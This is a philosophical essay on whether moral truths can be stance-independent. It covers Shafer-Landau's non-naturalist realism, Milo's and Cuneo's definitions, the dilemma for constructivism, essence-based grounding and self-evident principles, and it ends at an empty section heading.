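# Stance-independent moral truths and the difficulty of knowing them

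## The dispute over whether moral claims can be true

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks whether moral claims state facts, what those facts are like if they do, and how anyone could know them. First-order ethics asks which actions are right and which are wrong. Two people can agree that slavery was an abomination and still disagree about whether the sentence "slavery is wrong" can be true. Moral realists think that people use such sentences to try to state facts, and that they sometimes succeed. The American philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau defended a demanding version of this view in his 2003 book *Moral Realism: A Defence*. He holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them.

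The view is appealing because a society that abolishes slavery seems to have learned something. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Realism* (2005), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord suggests that talk of moral progress may make little sense without some standard that people could come to know. But if that standard does not depend on what people think, it is unclear how they could come to know it.

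### Four readings of one claim

The claim that it is wrong to punish someone known to be innocent is a useful example because few people dispute it outside contrived cases, so the argument can be about what sort of claim it is. Shafer-Landau gives a similar claim as one of his examples of a basic moral principle.

Non-cognitivists think a moral sentence expresses an attitude and states no fact. In 1936 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer compared "stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone, as Richard Joyce recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. On this view, a lawyer who says it is wrong to punish the innocent is expressing horror, which is neither true nor false. This explains rather well why moral judgments usually motivate the people who make them. Someone who called such punishment wrong but felt nothing about it would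 seem insincere or confused.

Non-cognitivists have trouble explaining why "wrong" behaves grammatically like any other predicate. A student can ask whether punishing the innocent is wrong, or argue that if it is wrong, then helping the police to do it is wrong too. The "if" clause expresses no disapproval, yet the reasoning seems valid. The quasi-realists Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard try to explain all of this talk in terms of attitudes, including talk of moral truth. They would be helped by minimalism about truth, which holds that to call a claim true is just to assert it again. Anyone willing to say that the punishment is wrong could then also say that it is true that the punishment is wrong. But the closer quasi-realists come to succeeding, the harder it is to say what they still deny. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, judged that non-cognitivists had not yet given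 the explanation of moral reasoning they had promised.

Error theorists take the grammar of moral claims at face value. They think the claim about punishing the innocent is meant to state a truth but is not true, which is how an atheist regards "God loves you." J. L. Mackie, the Australian philosopher who made the view famous in 1977, thought moral claims presuppose facts that by their nature require people to act in certain ways, and that the world contains no such facts. "It is morally permissible to punish the innocent" would need facts of the same sort, so it is also untrue on his view, and the theory gives judges no permission to do so.

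Finlay reports that Shafer-Landau and T. M. Scanlon, another realist, answer this by saying that our ordinary moral convictions carry so much authority that if a theory rejects them, we only have grounds to reject the theory. Most people are surer that it is wrong to punish the innocent than of any premise in Mackie's argument. But the answer works only if these convictions have authority, which the epistemic objections to realism put in doubt.

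Constructivists accept that the claim is true but disagree with Shafer-Landau about why. Carla Bagnoli's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) defines constructivism as the view that no normative facts fix the normative truths independently of what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions. Suppose the condition is that people must choose rules for their society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Nobody would accept a rule that lets courts jail the innocent, since anyone might turn out to be the prisoner. A realist could treat this refusal as a useful way of noticing that the practice is wrong, whereas a constructivist thinks the refusal is what *makes* it wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, John Rawls, the most influential constructivist of the twentieth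 century, explicitly held that the procedure of choice settles what the moral facts are and does not merely help people discover them.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce uses a diamond to show how some facts depend on opinion and others don't. A diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and everyone could be mistaken about that. But its value of $1,000 depends on us, and would fall if everyone thought it worth less. Constructivist moral truths depend less on current opinion than prices do, because what people would agree to under the right conditions can differ from what they think now. A whole society could therefore be wrong about how to treat the innocent. But these truths still depend on people's agreement, even if that agreement is only hypothetical.

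Shafer-Landau holds that it is true that punishing the innocent is wrong, and that it would remain true even if every court, voter and ideally rational chooser approved of such punishment.

### How much the word "realism" includes

Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of moral realism should require moral facts to be independent of human thought. In the July 2026 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sayre-McCord requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. He treats independence as a further commitment that some realists accept and others don't, partly because requiring mind-independence would seem to rule out realism about psychology, since psychological facts are facts about minds. By his definition, some constructivists can count as realists. Matthew Lutz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's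 *Moral Naturalism* (2006), includes independence in the definition. Other writers distinguish "minimal" from "robust" realism without debating the definition further.

The choice matters greatly for moral knowledge. If moral truth is what people would accept after reflecting under the right conditions, then good reflection and moral truth are connected by definition. The constructivist must still say which conditions are right and find out what people would accept under them. Shafer-Landau, unlike the constructivist, must explain how reflection reaches facts that are independent of it. Joyce points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that facts independent of our mental activity are precisely the ones we can all be mistaken about, so the wish for objective moral facts is in tension with the wish for guaranteed access to them. The epistemic objections are therefore most serious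 for the stronger view, which is what "moral realism" means from here on unless otherwise noted.

### Natural and non-natural facts

Realists also disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Naturalists think scientific methods can investigate moral facts. On a crude version of this view, wrongness is the property of causing needless suffering, so a careful enough study of prisoners and their families could show that a given punishment was wrong, much as a study can show that a drug is harmful. Non-naturalists think no such study could settle the matter, because it would leave open whether causing needless suffering is wrong.

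The British philosopher G. E. Moore gave this thought its classic form in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Someone might define "good" as a natural property, such as being pleasant. But a competent speaker can know that a thing is pleasant and still sensibly wonder whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands "triangle" can sensibly wonder whether a triangle has three sides. So "good" does not mean "pleasant", and since the same question stays open for every other natural property, Moore concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

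The last step of Moore's argument is weak, because two words can differ in meaning and still pick out the same thing. Before modern chemistry, people could sensibly wonder whether water was H2O, though it was H2O all along. An open question about meaning therefore does not settle what goodness is. Michael Ridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, describes a more careful version, in which these questions *seem* open to competent speakers and the simplest explanation is that they are open. Non-cognitivists reply that someone who admits a thing is pleasant has not yet decided whether to approve of it, so the question of whether it is good feels open even if "good" names no property. Moore's argument is still a problem for naturalists who try to define moral words in scientific terms, but much less of one for those who think we discover that goodness is identical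 to a natural property, as we did with water and H2O.

For decades philosophers tended to accept Moore's attack on naturalism, find his non-natural facts too mysterious and too hard to know about, and give up on objective moral facts altogether. By the end of the twentieth century, according to the review essay *Shafer-Landau and Moral Realism*, Moore's position had arguably become the last resort of metaethics. Shafer-Landau's book revived it in 2003. In 2011, Derek Parfit, in the second volume of *On What Matters*, and David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously*, also defended non-naturalism.

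Shafer-Landau is an unusual non-naturalist because he holds that more basic natural facts entirely constitute the moral facts. The wrongness of a particular punishment would consist in such things as the prisoner's innocence, the judge's knowledge of it and the harm done. Many naturalists would agree, and *Moral Realism*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found his position not far from theirs. He does deny that moral properties are identical to the descriptive properties that make them up. But according to Lutz in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks we gain moral knowledge by intuition and by adjusting principles and judgments to one another, rather than by the methods of science. Some critics reply that he is really a naturalist. Even if his label is right, it mainly describes his view of moral knowledge, and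 he would have little other support for it if that view failed.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether there are moral truths, what makes them true, and how we could know them are three separate questions. Realism in Shafer-Landau's sense answers the first and part of the second, but not the third.

A moral sceptic denies that there is moral knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce distinguishes three ways of being a moral sceptic, assuming that knowledge requires a belief that is both true and justified. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs, error theorists deny that any of them are true, and other sceptics deny that any of them are justified. A realist can take the third position, holding that there is a fact about whether we may punish the innocent and that nobody's opinion settles it, but that nobody is in a position to say what it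 is. A constructivist, meanwhile, can reject robust realism and still believe in plenty of moral knowledge, just as one can know the price of a diamond even though it depends on how people value it.

So an argument that we could never know stance-independent moral truths would not prove that there are none, but it would weaken the case for realism. Much of the case for thinking that some moral claims are true rests on confidence in particular ones, like the claim about the innocent. Anyone who concedes that this confidence is groundless loses much of the reason to be a realist.

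Relativism is also a separate issue from stance-independence. A relativist thinks that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group it concerns. Someone could consistently hold that different duties bind different castes and that this is true whatever anyone thinks. That view, though perhaps unattractive, would be both relativist and stance-independent.

### Knowledge, justification and how a belief loses its support

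A belief is justified when it has the right sort of connection to the truth. Some philosophers think this connection consists in evidence or good reasons, others in a reliable process that produced the belief. On most accounts, a justified belief can be false, as when a jury convicts on convincing evidence that was forged, and an unjustified belief can be true, like a lucky guess. It also matters what a belief is based on. A man may correctly believe he is safe from vampires and have a good reason to believe it, namely that there are none, but hold the belief only because he eats a lot of garlic.

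A true, well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge if it depends too much on luck. In a well-known case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a driver looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn, unaware that nearly all the other apparent barns in the district are papier-mâché copies. His belief is true and reasonable, but most philosophers hesitate to say he knows that it is a barn.

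Most of our knowledge depends on experience. We have to observe bachelors, or ask people who have, to find out whether they are all untidy. Knowledge is a priori when it needs no experience beyond what it takes to understand the claim, as with "all bachelors are unmarried" or "2 + 3 = 5". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* notes that few philosophers deny that we can know a priori that murder is wrong, because that follows from what "murder" means. But "wrong to punish" is not obviously part of the definition of "innocent", so if we can know by thinking alone that it is wrong to punish the innocent, that thinking must do more than analyze the meaning of a word. Even if this principle is a priori, we still need evidence such as testimony and fingerprints to find out whether a particular defendant is innocent.

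A person can also lose a justification she once had, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates two ways this can happen. In the first example, a woman believes there is a sheep in a field, and the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. She now has a reason to think her belief is false, which philosophers call a rebutting defeater. In the second, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The visitor now has an undercutting defeater, which takes away his reason for thinking the widgets are red, because they would look red under those lamps in any case. He still has no reason to think they are some other colour, and they may well be red.

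Several of the best-known objections to knowledge of stance-independent moral truths are undercutting objections. Suppose a woman learns that a hypnotist implanted her conviction that punishing the innocent is wrong, and that he chose it by tossing a coin. She has no new reason to think such punishment is acceptable. But if the conviction was all she had to go on, she no longer has a reason to think it wrong either, and would need one that does not depend on the hypnosis.

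## What it means for a moral truth to be stance-independent

Shafer-Landau says early in *Moral Realism: A Defence* that some moral truths hold independently of any preferred perspective. He adds that the standards that fix the moral facts are not made true by "ratification from within any given actual or hypothetical perspective" (quoted in *Shafer-Landau and Moral Realism*). For example, he thinks that punishing the innocent would still be wrong if every ideally rational chooser approved of it.

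The definition is about moral standards rather than particular moral facts. "It is wrong to punish people known to be innocent" is a standard. Whether a certain judge acted wrongly depends both on that standard and on what the judge did, knew and intended. So Shafer-Landau can agree that many moral facts depend on people's mental states. He denies only that anybody's approval makes the standard correct.

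The word "hypothetical" separates him from most constructivists, who make moral truth depend on a perspective that nobody may ever have occupied.

### Where the term comes from

Ronald Milo introduced the phrase "stance-independent" in *Contractarian Constructivism* (1995) to describe a kind of moral truth that he thought did not exist. In the article, he thanks Shafer-Landau for extensive comments.

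Milo needed a new term because the existing definitions of realism were too broad. David Brink, for example, had defined it as the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on our evidence for them, though he admitted that this was not quite enough. Milo pointed out that even a crude subjectivism meets this condition. Suppose "good for Tom" means only that Tom wants it. Then there is a fact about what is good for Tom, and it does not depend on anyone's evidence, but hardly anyone would call this view realism.

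Milo distinguished two kinds of mind-dependence, because requiring moral facts to be entirely independent of minds would exclude too much. Moral facts are *weakly* mind-dependent if they consist partly of mental states, as when an act is wrong partly because it hurts. They are *strongly* mind-dependent if other facts matter morally only because somebody takes an attitude towards them, or would do so under ideal conditions. Milo calls such an attitude a stance, and his examples include beliefs, desires and feelings. A moral fact is stance-independent if it is not strongly mind-dependent.

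In *Moral Stance-Independence*, Terence Cuneo words the idea differently from Shafer-Landau. He calls a fact stance-independent, roughly, if there is a full metaphysical story about it that mentions no attitude or attitudinal activity, actual or counterfactual. A metaphysical story explains what makes something the case, not how anyone found it out or came to care about it.

Cuneo's wording applies to facts directly, so it is stricter than the 2003 definition about particular duties, as the case of promises will show. It is also more lenient in one way, because it requires only one complete explanation that doesn't involve stances. Suppose God forbids cruelty, and that either his forbidding it or the suffering it causes is enough by itself to make it wrong. The wrongness then has two complete explanations. Since the one based on suffering doesn't involve stances, the wrongness is stance-independent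 under Cuneo's wording.

### Hard cases

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce reports the worry that describing moral realism as belief in mind-independent moral facts makes it trivially false, since the moral status of an action nearly always depends on someone's intentions, pleasures or pains. He replies that whether a woman called Mary believes something is a fact about her mind, but our judging that she believes it does not make her believe it, and we could all be mistaken. In the same way, the pain Mary caused can make her action wrong without anyone's judgment making it wrong.

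Some philosophers hold that a sensation is unpleasant only because the person feeling it dislikes it. If they are right, a headache is bad partly because of an attitude, and Cuneo's full story about that headache has to include that attitude. But the sufferer's dislike does not create the standard that it is bad for people to have sensations they dislike. A realist can say that this standard would hold even if a stoical sufferer sincerely denied that his headache was bad for him.

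Promises look like a better counterexample. If Anna promises to drive her neighbour to hospital, she gains a duty because she chose to take it on, and the neighbour can cancel it by letting her off. The duty therefore depends on what the two of them decide. But neither of them decided that promises bind, and Anna cannot escape her duty by deciding that they don't. The 2003 definition applies here only to the standard that people should keep their promises, so Anna's duty is not a counterexample to it. On Cuneo's wording, her duty is probably stance-dependent, since a full account of it must include what she undertook. This is consistent with Cuneo's view, because Cuneo claims only that a range of moral facts is stance-independent. The fact that promises bind could be one of them even if Anna's duty is not.

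Rules of etiquette depend entirely on people's stances. In some countries it is rude to show a host the soles of one's feet. If people there stopped minding, the rule would lapse, and nobody would have made a mistake. Shafer-Landau treats the law the same way in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Russ Shafer-Landau on the Reality of Morality*. Driving at 50 miles an hour in a 20-mile-an-hour zone is illegal, and we can easily explain how people know this, but it was not true before people made laws. He says constructivists think morality is more or less like this.

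Custom can still make a moral difference. A guest who shows his soles to humiliate his host does a wrong he could not have done without the custom. Custom plays the same role here as Anna's promise did. It changes which acts count as insults, but if realists are right, the standard against gratuitous insults does not depend on custom.

A divine command is also a stance, though no human takes it. The divine command theory, as Shafer-Landau describes it to Carroll, holds that an act is right if and only if God commands it, and *because* he commands it. Someone who accepts this theory can agree with realists that human opinion has no bearing on morality, but the theory makes moral truth depend on God's will, and therefore stance-dependent in Shafer-Landau's sense. A religious believer could instead hold that we owe God obedience because he created us and we ought to be grateful. On that view,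 God's commands create duties in the way promises do, and the requirement to be grateful does not itself come from a command.

The ideal-observer theory is the hardest theory to tell apart from realism. It says that acts are wrong if a fully informed and impartial observer would disapprove of them. Milo imagines applying it to hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that acts are wrong if they fail to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. One utilitarian thinks such acts are wrong because the ideal observer would disapprove of them. Another thinks their wrongness consists in their failure to maximize pleasure, and that an ideal observer would disapprove because he noticed this failure. The two would agree about every possible case and disagree only about whether the observer's disapproval makes the acts wrong. The second thinks it doesn't, so only he believes in stance-independent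 moral truths.

A moral truth is stance-independent if it does not hold because of anyone's attitudes, actual or ideal. Asking whether an act would still be wrong if everyone approved of it is not enough to test this. An ideal-observer theorist can also say yes, because actual people are not ideal observers. Finding that moral truth and ideal approval always go together would not settle the question either, since a realist might expect a sufficiently good judge's approval to match the moral truth.

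### What the definition leaves open

People often use "objective" to mean universal, exceptionless, certain or generally agreed, and stance-independence is none of these.

Duties that differ by caste could be stance-independent without being universal. In Milo's theory, by contrast, moral standards are universal but stance-dependent, because they are the standards that any group of people would choose once they set aside their local preferences.

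Whether a moral principle is stance-independent is also a separate question from whether it has exceptions. The rule that a chess bishop moves diagonally has no exceptions, but people made it up. Many of the principles Shafer-Landau believes in do have exceptions, or at least can be outweighed. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold only other things being equal and do not logically settle what to do in a given case. He can think it a stance-independent truth that selling another's secrets for personal gain is wrong and still be undecided about a spy who needs the money to feed her children.

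The view doesn't require certainty either, and Shafer-Landau readily admits to Carroll that he may be mistaken. Constructivists can also allow for undiscovered moral truths. Milo says his hypothetical choosers might prohibit capital punishment even though nobody has yet found a convincing argument against it.

Agreement between cultures might be some evidence for a moral claim, but it could not be what makes the claim true in Shafer-Landau's sense.

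The truth of a moral claim is easily confused with its authority over the people it applies to. Finlay distinguishes the view that moral facts do not consist in anyone's attitudes from the view that morality has authority over people whatever they want. Someone could think it a stance-independent truth that theft is wrong and also think that a thief who doesn't care has no reason to stop. Shafer-Landau believes that moral facts are stance-independent and that they necessarily give people reasons to act, but he needs a separate argument for each claim.

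### The dilemma for constructivism

Shafer-Landau's simplest objection to constructivism is that nobody's say-so makes an act right or wrong. We are all biased and ignorant in ways we cannot fully correct, he tells Carroll, so he cannot see how our attitudes could have the authority to settle what morality requires. Carroll, a constructivist, replies that this begs the question, because bias is a defect in a judge only if there is already something to get right. Nobody thinks, on Carroll's view, that the people who wrote the rules of basketball could have got them wrong in that sense.

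Shafer-Landau concedes the point and turns to what constructivism implies. If a society decided after reflection that women should be second-class citizens, a constructivist of Carroll's kind would have to say that this was morally right there. Carroll accepts that he has to bite the bullet. Other constructivists do not, because they think moral truth depends on the choices of idealized judges who would never agree to such a thing. Complaints about human bias do not touch them either, since their judges have no biases. In the 2003 book Shafer-Landau has a different argument for these opponents, which goes roughly as follows:

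1. According to the constructivist, the basic moral standards are true because certain judges would accept them under certain conditions.
2. The description of the judges and their conditions either includes moral requirements, such as that the judges treat everyone fairly, or leaves them out.
3. If it includes them, the verdict cannot be what makes those requirements correct, because they have to be in place before the judges can reach one. Some moral truths then precede the verdict, as realists say.
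4. If it leaves them out, nothing ensures that the judges will accept anything we could recognize as morality. They might approve of punishing the innocent.
5. A theory on which moral truth could turn out like that is not a believable theory of moral truth.

The conclusion is that constructivists either rely on moral truths that nobody constructed or fail to describe morality at all.

The argument goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. If God forbids murder because it is wrong, then his forbidding it is not what makes it wrong. A passage in the Henry Center's *If there is no God, Murder Isn't Wrong* asks why we could not then base the prohibition on God's reasons and leave out the command. If murder is instead wrong only because God forbids it, then he had no moral reason to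 forbid it, and murder would have been fine if he had commanded it.

Theists often answer that a loving God could never command murder. This reply resembles the constructivist's stipulation that her ideal observer is benevolent, and it invites the same objection. If God's commands can settle right and wrong because he is loving, it seems that love must already be good before he commands anything. Shafer-Landau adds in the interview that if even a perfect being's say-so does not make an act right, ours certainly doesn't.

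Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. Calling an observer benevolent describes her psychology without asserting that benevolence is good, and even a person with no moral views could use the description. Choosing a benevolent observer over a cruel one may presuppose a moral truth, but the realist needs to show that the constructivist has no other way to justify this choice.

### Three ways out for the constructivist

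Milo had already tried to avoid both halves of the dilemma. His hypothetical contractors choose rules for living together, but they have no beliefs about how people ought to treat one another. They want only what almost all people want, such as love, respect, freedom and economic security, and to avoid pain, injury and death. They are also rational, know the relevant general facts and must choose impartially, perhaps because they do not know which people they will turn out to be. Milo thinks these contractors would prohibit lying, rape and torture. They would permit breaking a promise to prevent serious harm, but not merely for slightly better results, since promises would then be useless. They would also require people to save a life if doing so would only get their clothes wet.

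The contractors have so little to reason from that many questions stay open. For example, they may not be able to decide how much a person must sacrifice to save a stranger, because people weigh such things differently and the contractors have set those differences aside. Milo accepts this, and thinks that some hard cases have no correct answer and that different societies might settle them by convention.

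Milo also admits that anyone who asks what wrongness is must already have some examples in mind. One of his is torturing people for amusement. If the contractors turned out to permit it, he would change his description of the contractors and keep the example. Critics could call this a covert appeal to self-evident moral truths. Milo replies that he assumes torture is wrong and asks what its wrongness consists in, without trying to prove that it is wrong.

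This seems a fair reply to premise 3. Chemists had to start with samples that everyone called water to find out what water was, but it does not follow that the samples were water before they were H2O. Similarly, we might need to know that torture is wrong in order to describe the contractors correctly, even though their choice is what makes torture wrong. Milo's requirement of impartiality is harder to excuse. He concedes that it prejudices his theory against ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue only his own interests, but he accepts this because he considers egoism a theory of rationality rather than of morality. A realist will say that impartiality matters because other people matter as much as we do, and that the contractors' choice did not create this moral truth.

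Milo's theory also depends on human desires, which could have been different. If people had evolved to care little about freedom, his contractors might have permitted slavery. He could reply that the desires we actually have determine what is wrong in every imaginable case, or that enslaving creatures who did not mind it would be a different sort of act. Either reply might work, but a realist who thinks slavery violates people's dignity will find both unsatisfying.

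The philosopher Sharon Street responds more boldly, by rejecting premise 5. Bagnoli, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes constructivists as tying normative truths to the practical standpoint. For Street, this is the standpoint of someone who values things, and a person has reason to do whatever follows from her own values once she has the non-moral facts right. What follows depends on what valuing involves. Someone who says she wants above all to be a doctor, but sees no reason to do anything she knows is necessary to become one, does not really value being a doctor. Valuing a goal therefore requires seeing some reason to do what one knows is necessary to achieve it. This requirement is not a moral one, so premise 3 does not apply to it.

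Street accepts that such an approach guarantees nothing about what people have reason to do. She imagines a perfectly consistent Caligula who values torturing others above all else, and concludes that he has most reason to torture them. She thinks the rest of us have every reason to stop him, but that he has made no mistake. Realists regard this conclusion as a refutation of her view, but Street finds it easier to believe than realism, chiefly because of an evolutionary argument against realism. People like this Caligula are also very rare, if there are any, since people's values nearly always include some concern for others.

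Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, rejects premise 4 instead. She thinks that acting at all involves requirements that lead everyone to morality, and that we don't need to assume any of these requirements are moral. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, a person has to see herself as something she values being, such as a mother or a scientist. But she needs to see herself this way only because she is a reflective creature who cannot act without reasons. So if she values being any of these things, she must also value her own humanity, by which Korsgaard means this capacity to act for reasons. Korsgaard adds that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so a person cannot treat her own humanity as a source of reasons and ignore everyone else's. On this view, Caligula is inconsistent even if he doesn't notice it.

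Finlay explains Korsgaard's view with a game of musical chairs. The winner is the last player sitting after a properly played game, and we can check that the players followed the rules without knowing in advance who should win. Korsgaard likewise thinks that a moral claim is true because the correct procedure leads to it. The difficulty is that people invented the rules of musical chairs, while she needs rules that nobody who acts can opt out of.

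If Korsgaard's argument worked, it would defeat the dilemma. Most critics think it fails at the last step, which moves from my having to value my own humanity to my having to value yours. An egoist could consistently accept that his capacity for reason matters to him and that yours matters to you, without valuing yours himself. Enoch objects that if certain commitments are part of being an agent, a person might ask why he should be an agent rather than something very similar that lacks them. Korsgaard's defenders reply that he cannot ask for a reason without already being an agent. But being unable to escape a commitment does not show that it is correct.

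The dilemma therefore does not refute every constructivist, but each must either give up a claim or defend a further one. Street gives up the claim that Caligula is mistaken, Korsgaard takes on a very ambitious argument about agency, and Milo has to explain why impartiality is not itself a prior moral truth.

### Essences in *The Moral Universe*

If nobody's attitudes make the basic moral standards true, realists still have to explain what does. John Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call this the Arché Question, after the Greek word for an origin or first principle. In *The Source of Normativity* (2023), they complain that very few realists have addressed it, and that those who did seem to deny that it needs an answer.

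In *The Moral Universe* (2024), Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that moral standards hold because of the essences of things. They define the essence of something as what it is to be that thing. Having 79 protons in each atom is part of the essence of gold, while its use in wedding rings is an accident of human taste. They think the moral status of some kinds of action is likewise part of their essence. On their view, wrongness is part of what it is to torture innocent people wantonly, so no full account of what such torture is can leave out its wrongness.

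The book uses two arguments, named for sufficiency and modality, to get from this claim to stance-independence. Cuneo also offers two arguments, and says both depend on the idea that essences explain the most fundamental moral facts. An argument from sufficiency would roughly be that if being wrong is part of what wanton torture is, then its nature is enough to explain why it is wrong. Nobody's approval or disapproval is part of that nature, so the complete explanation mentions no stance. An argument from modality would start from the thought that a thing could not exist without its essence. Wanton torture would then be wrong in every possible situation, including those in which all the judges approve of it, so its wrongness cannot depend on what they think.

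This adds considerably to the 2003 book, in which Shafer-Landau, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews noted, treated the necessary link between moral and descriptive properties as having no further explanation. Essences also give him a new way to say what makes his realism non-naturalist. The central idea for Bengson and colleagues is that one cannot say what certain moral properties are without using normative terms. *What is Non-Naturalism?* (2021) also uses essences to characterize the position.

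It is less clear that essences help against constructivists, because constructivists can appeal to them too. Milo says that being wrong consists in being prohibited by the rules that the contractors would choose. This is a claim about the essence of wrongness, and if it is true, the full explanation of why torture is wrong does mention a stance. He would either deny the sufficiency argument's premise that nobody's approval is part of the nature of torture, or say that the explanation has left out the nature of wrongness. He could also try to resist the modality argument by fixing the contractors' desires once and for all. Something other than the notion of essence must therefore decide between the two accounts, perhaps the dilemma for constructivism. Bengson and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say that they aim to build the strongest version of their theory, and they draw no conclusion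 about which metaethical theory is best.

Other philosophers distrust essences. O'Dwyer (2024) recounts that W. V. Quine saw no principled way to sort a thing's essential properties from the rest, and concluded that essences belong to our descriptions of things. Hilary Putnam thought that knowing essences would take a god's-eye view of the world. O'Dwyer observes that such critics have mostly worried about how words refer or about keeping theories simple, and have only touched on how we could know essences. Quine's doubt is especially awkward for moral realists. If essences come from how we describe things, then an essence that includes wrongness might just reflect the fact that we describe torture with disapproval, in which case the realist would be relying on a stance.

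A third doubt is that the explanation explains little. At *Exploring The Moral Universe* (2025), a Harvard University workshop on the book, Matt Bedke called his talk "Moral Essence: A God of the Gaps?" The phrase usually refers to invoking God wherever science has not yet found an explanation. Someone who asks why wanton torture is wrong and hears that wrongness is part of what it is may well feel that they have only heard the claim repeated more emphatically. Bengson and colleagues can reply that every explanation ends somewhere, and that the explanation of why gold has 79 protons also ends in what gold is. The comparison is imperfect, because chemists had independent evidence about protons, whereas it is not obvious what evidence could persuade a critic who doubts that wrongness belongs to the essence of torture.

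One argument for stance-independent moral truths relies partly on the claim that some moral truths are conceptual truths, so that people who deny them have an inadequate grasp of the concepts. In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) objected to an earlier version of this claim because it implies that error theorists like Mackie do not fully understand the moral concepts they write about, though Mackie seems to have understood the word "wrong" perfectly well.

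### Why even an ideal judge could be wrong

Suppose a panel of judges knows every non-moral fact, has no biases, never reasons badly and has unlimited time to think. It concludes that a doctor may kill one patient to save five others. If the panel meets a constructivist's conditions, it cannot be mistaken, because its verdict makes the killing permissible. Milo holds that what his contractors would prohibit is wrong by its very nature. He stresses that he does not treat their choice as a reliable sign of what is wrong, because a sign could be mistaken.

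Shafer-Landau cannot say this, because on his view the panel's information, impartiality and patience do not make its verdict true. The panel might be wrong about the doctor, though this doesn't mean that it probably is. But because he relies on adjusting principles and judgments to one another, he has a pressing need to explain how reflection could reach the truth. A set of moral beliefs could be coherent and still be entirely false. Milo, discussing other contractarians, remarks that it is unclear why this sort of coherence should count as evidence that a moral belief is true.

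Shafer-Landau accepts that some moral facts may be unknowable, and that we may be unable to know whether our ways of finding them are reliable. Hallvard Lillehammer, reviewing Shafer-Landau's 2003 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found this extremely puzzling. We can easily believe that there are facts about distant stars that nobody will ever discover, but it makes little sense to suppose that there is a correct way to lay out knives and forks that nobody could ever detect. Lillehammer thinks morality looks more like table manners than like stars, because people developed both moral systems and manners to serve their own needs and purposes.

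The comparison does not settle the matter, because people also developed arithmetic to serve their needs, and there may well be truths about numbers that nobody will ever prove. Still, Shafer-Landau says that the sciences do not study moral facts, so he cannot simply liken them to facts about stars. He could remove the worry about ideal judges by defining an ideal judge as one who always gets moral questions right, but then we would have to know the right answers before we could tell whether a judge was ideal.

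## How Shafer-Landau thinks moral truths are known

Shafer-Landau thinks that even an ideal judge could be mistaken about morality, so he has to explain how ordinary people ever get it right, which he tries to do in the last part of *Moral Realism: A Defence*. He thinks people can know some general moral principles simply by understanding and thinking about them, and that they can know a particular act is right or wrong if they reach that verdict by a reliable way of thinking.

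He needs principles of this kind because reasons have to stop somewhere. A teacher may believe that a boy should not have mocked a classmate's stammer because it hurt her, and that he should not have hurt her because she had done nothing to deserve it, but anyone can go on asking why. Ryan Fanselow explains that the regress ends only if some beliefs are justified without support from further beliefs. Foundationalists think there are such beliefs, and when moral foundationalists explain what is special about them, they usually say that the claims are self-evident. Self-evident principles would also help Shafer-Landau with the worry that a coherent set of moral beliefs could be entirely false, because some of the beliefs he adjusts to one another would already have had their own support.

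### Self-evident principles

Shafer-Landau calls a claim self-evident if adequately understanding and attending to it is enough to justify someone in believing it. In his review of the book, Lillehammer lists some of Shafer-Landau's examples: other things being equal, it is wrong to enjoy someone else's pain, to taunt or threaten vulnerable people, to prosecute and punish innocent people, or to sell someone else's secrets just for the money.

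A self-evident claim need not be obvious. For example, if nobody had ever had a brother or sister, nobody would have had a first cousin. Most people have to think for a moment to see this, but they don't have to look anything up. A moral principle may take longer, because understanding it adequately takes more than knowing what the words mean. A small child can follow the sentence "it is wrong to taunt the vulnerable" without much idea of what taunting does to a person, or of how it differs from teasing a friend.

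People can also think a claim is self-evident when it is false. Many logicians once found it evident that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. He found that it would be a member of itself if and only if it was not, so there can be no such set. Someone who accepts Shafer-Landau's list of principles could likewise discover that one of them is false.

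Self-evident claims also need not be generally accepted. Under Shafer-Landau's definition, understanding a self-evident claim is enough to *justify* believing it, but someone can understand it and still not believe it. Older intuitionists tended to think that anyone who properly understood a self-evident moral truth would have to accept it, yet some moral philosophers seem to understand these claims and reject them. A woman can have ample evidence that her business partner is stealing from her and refuse to believe it, and a philosopher committed to a theory could similarly reject a moral claim they have justification to believe. People may also reasonably disagree about what guilt or property consists in, and so about what a principle forbids.

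The word "adequately" is a weak point in the definition. If understanding a principle adequately meant understanding it well enough to see that it is true, everyone who rejected it would by definition fail to understand it adequately, and self-evidence would explain nothing. Shafer-Landau therefore needs a test of understanding that a person could pass while rejecting the principle, such as being able to say what follows from it and recognize cases of taunting.

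### From a principle to a verdict

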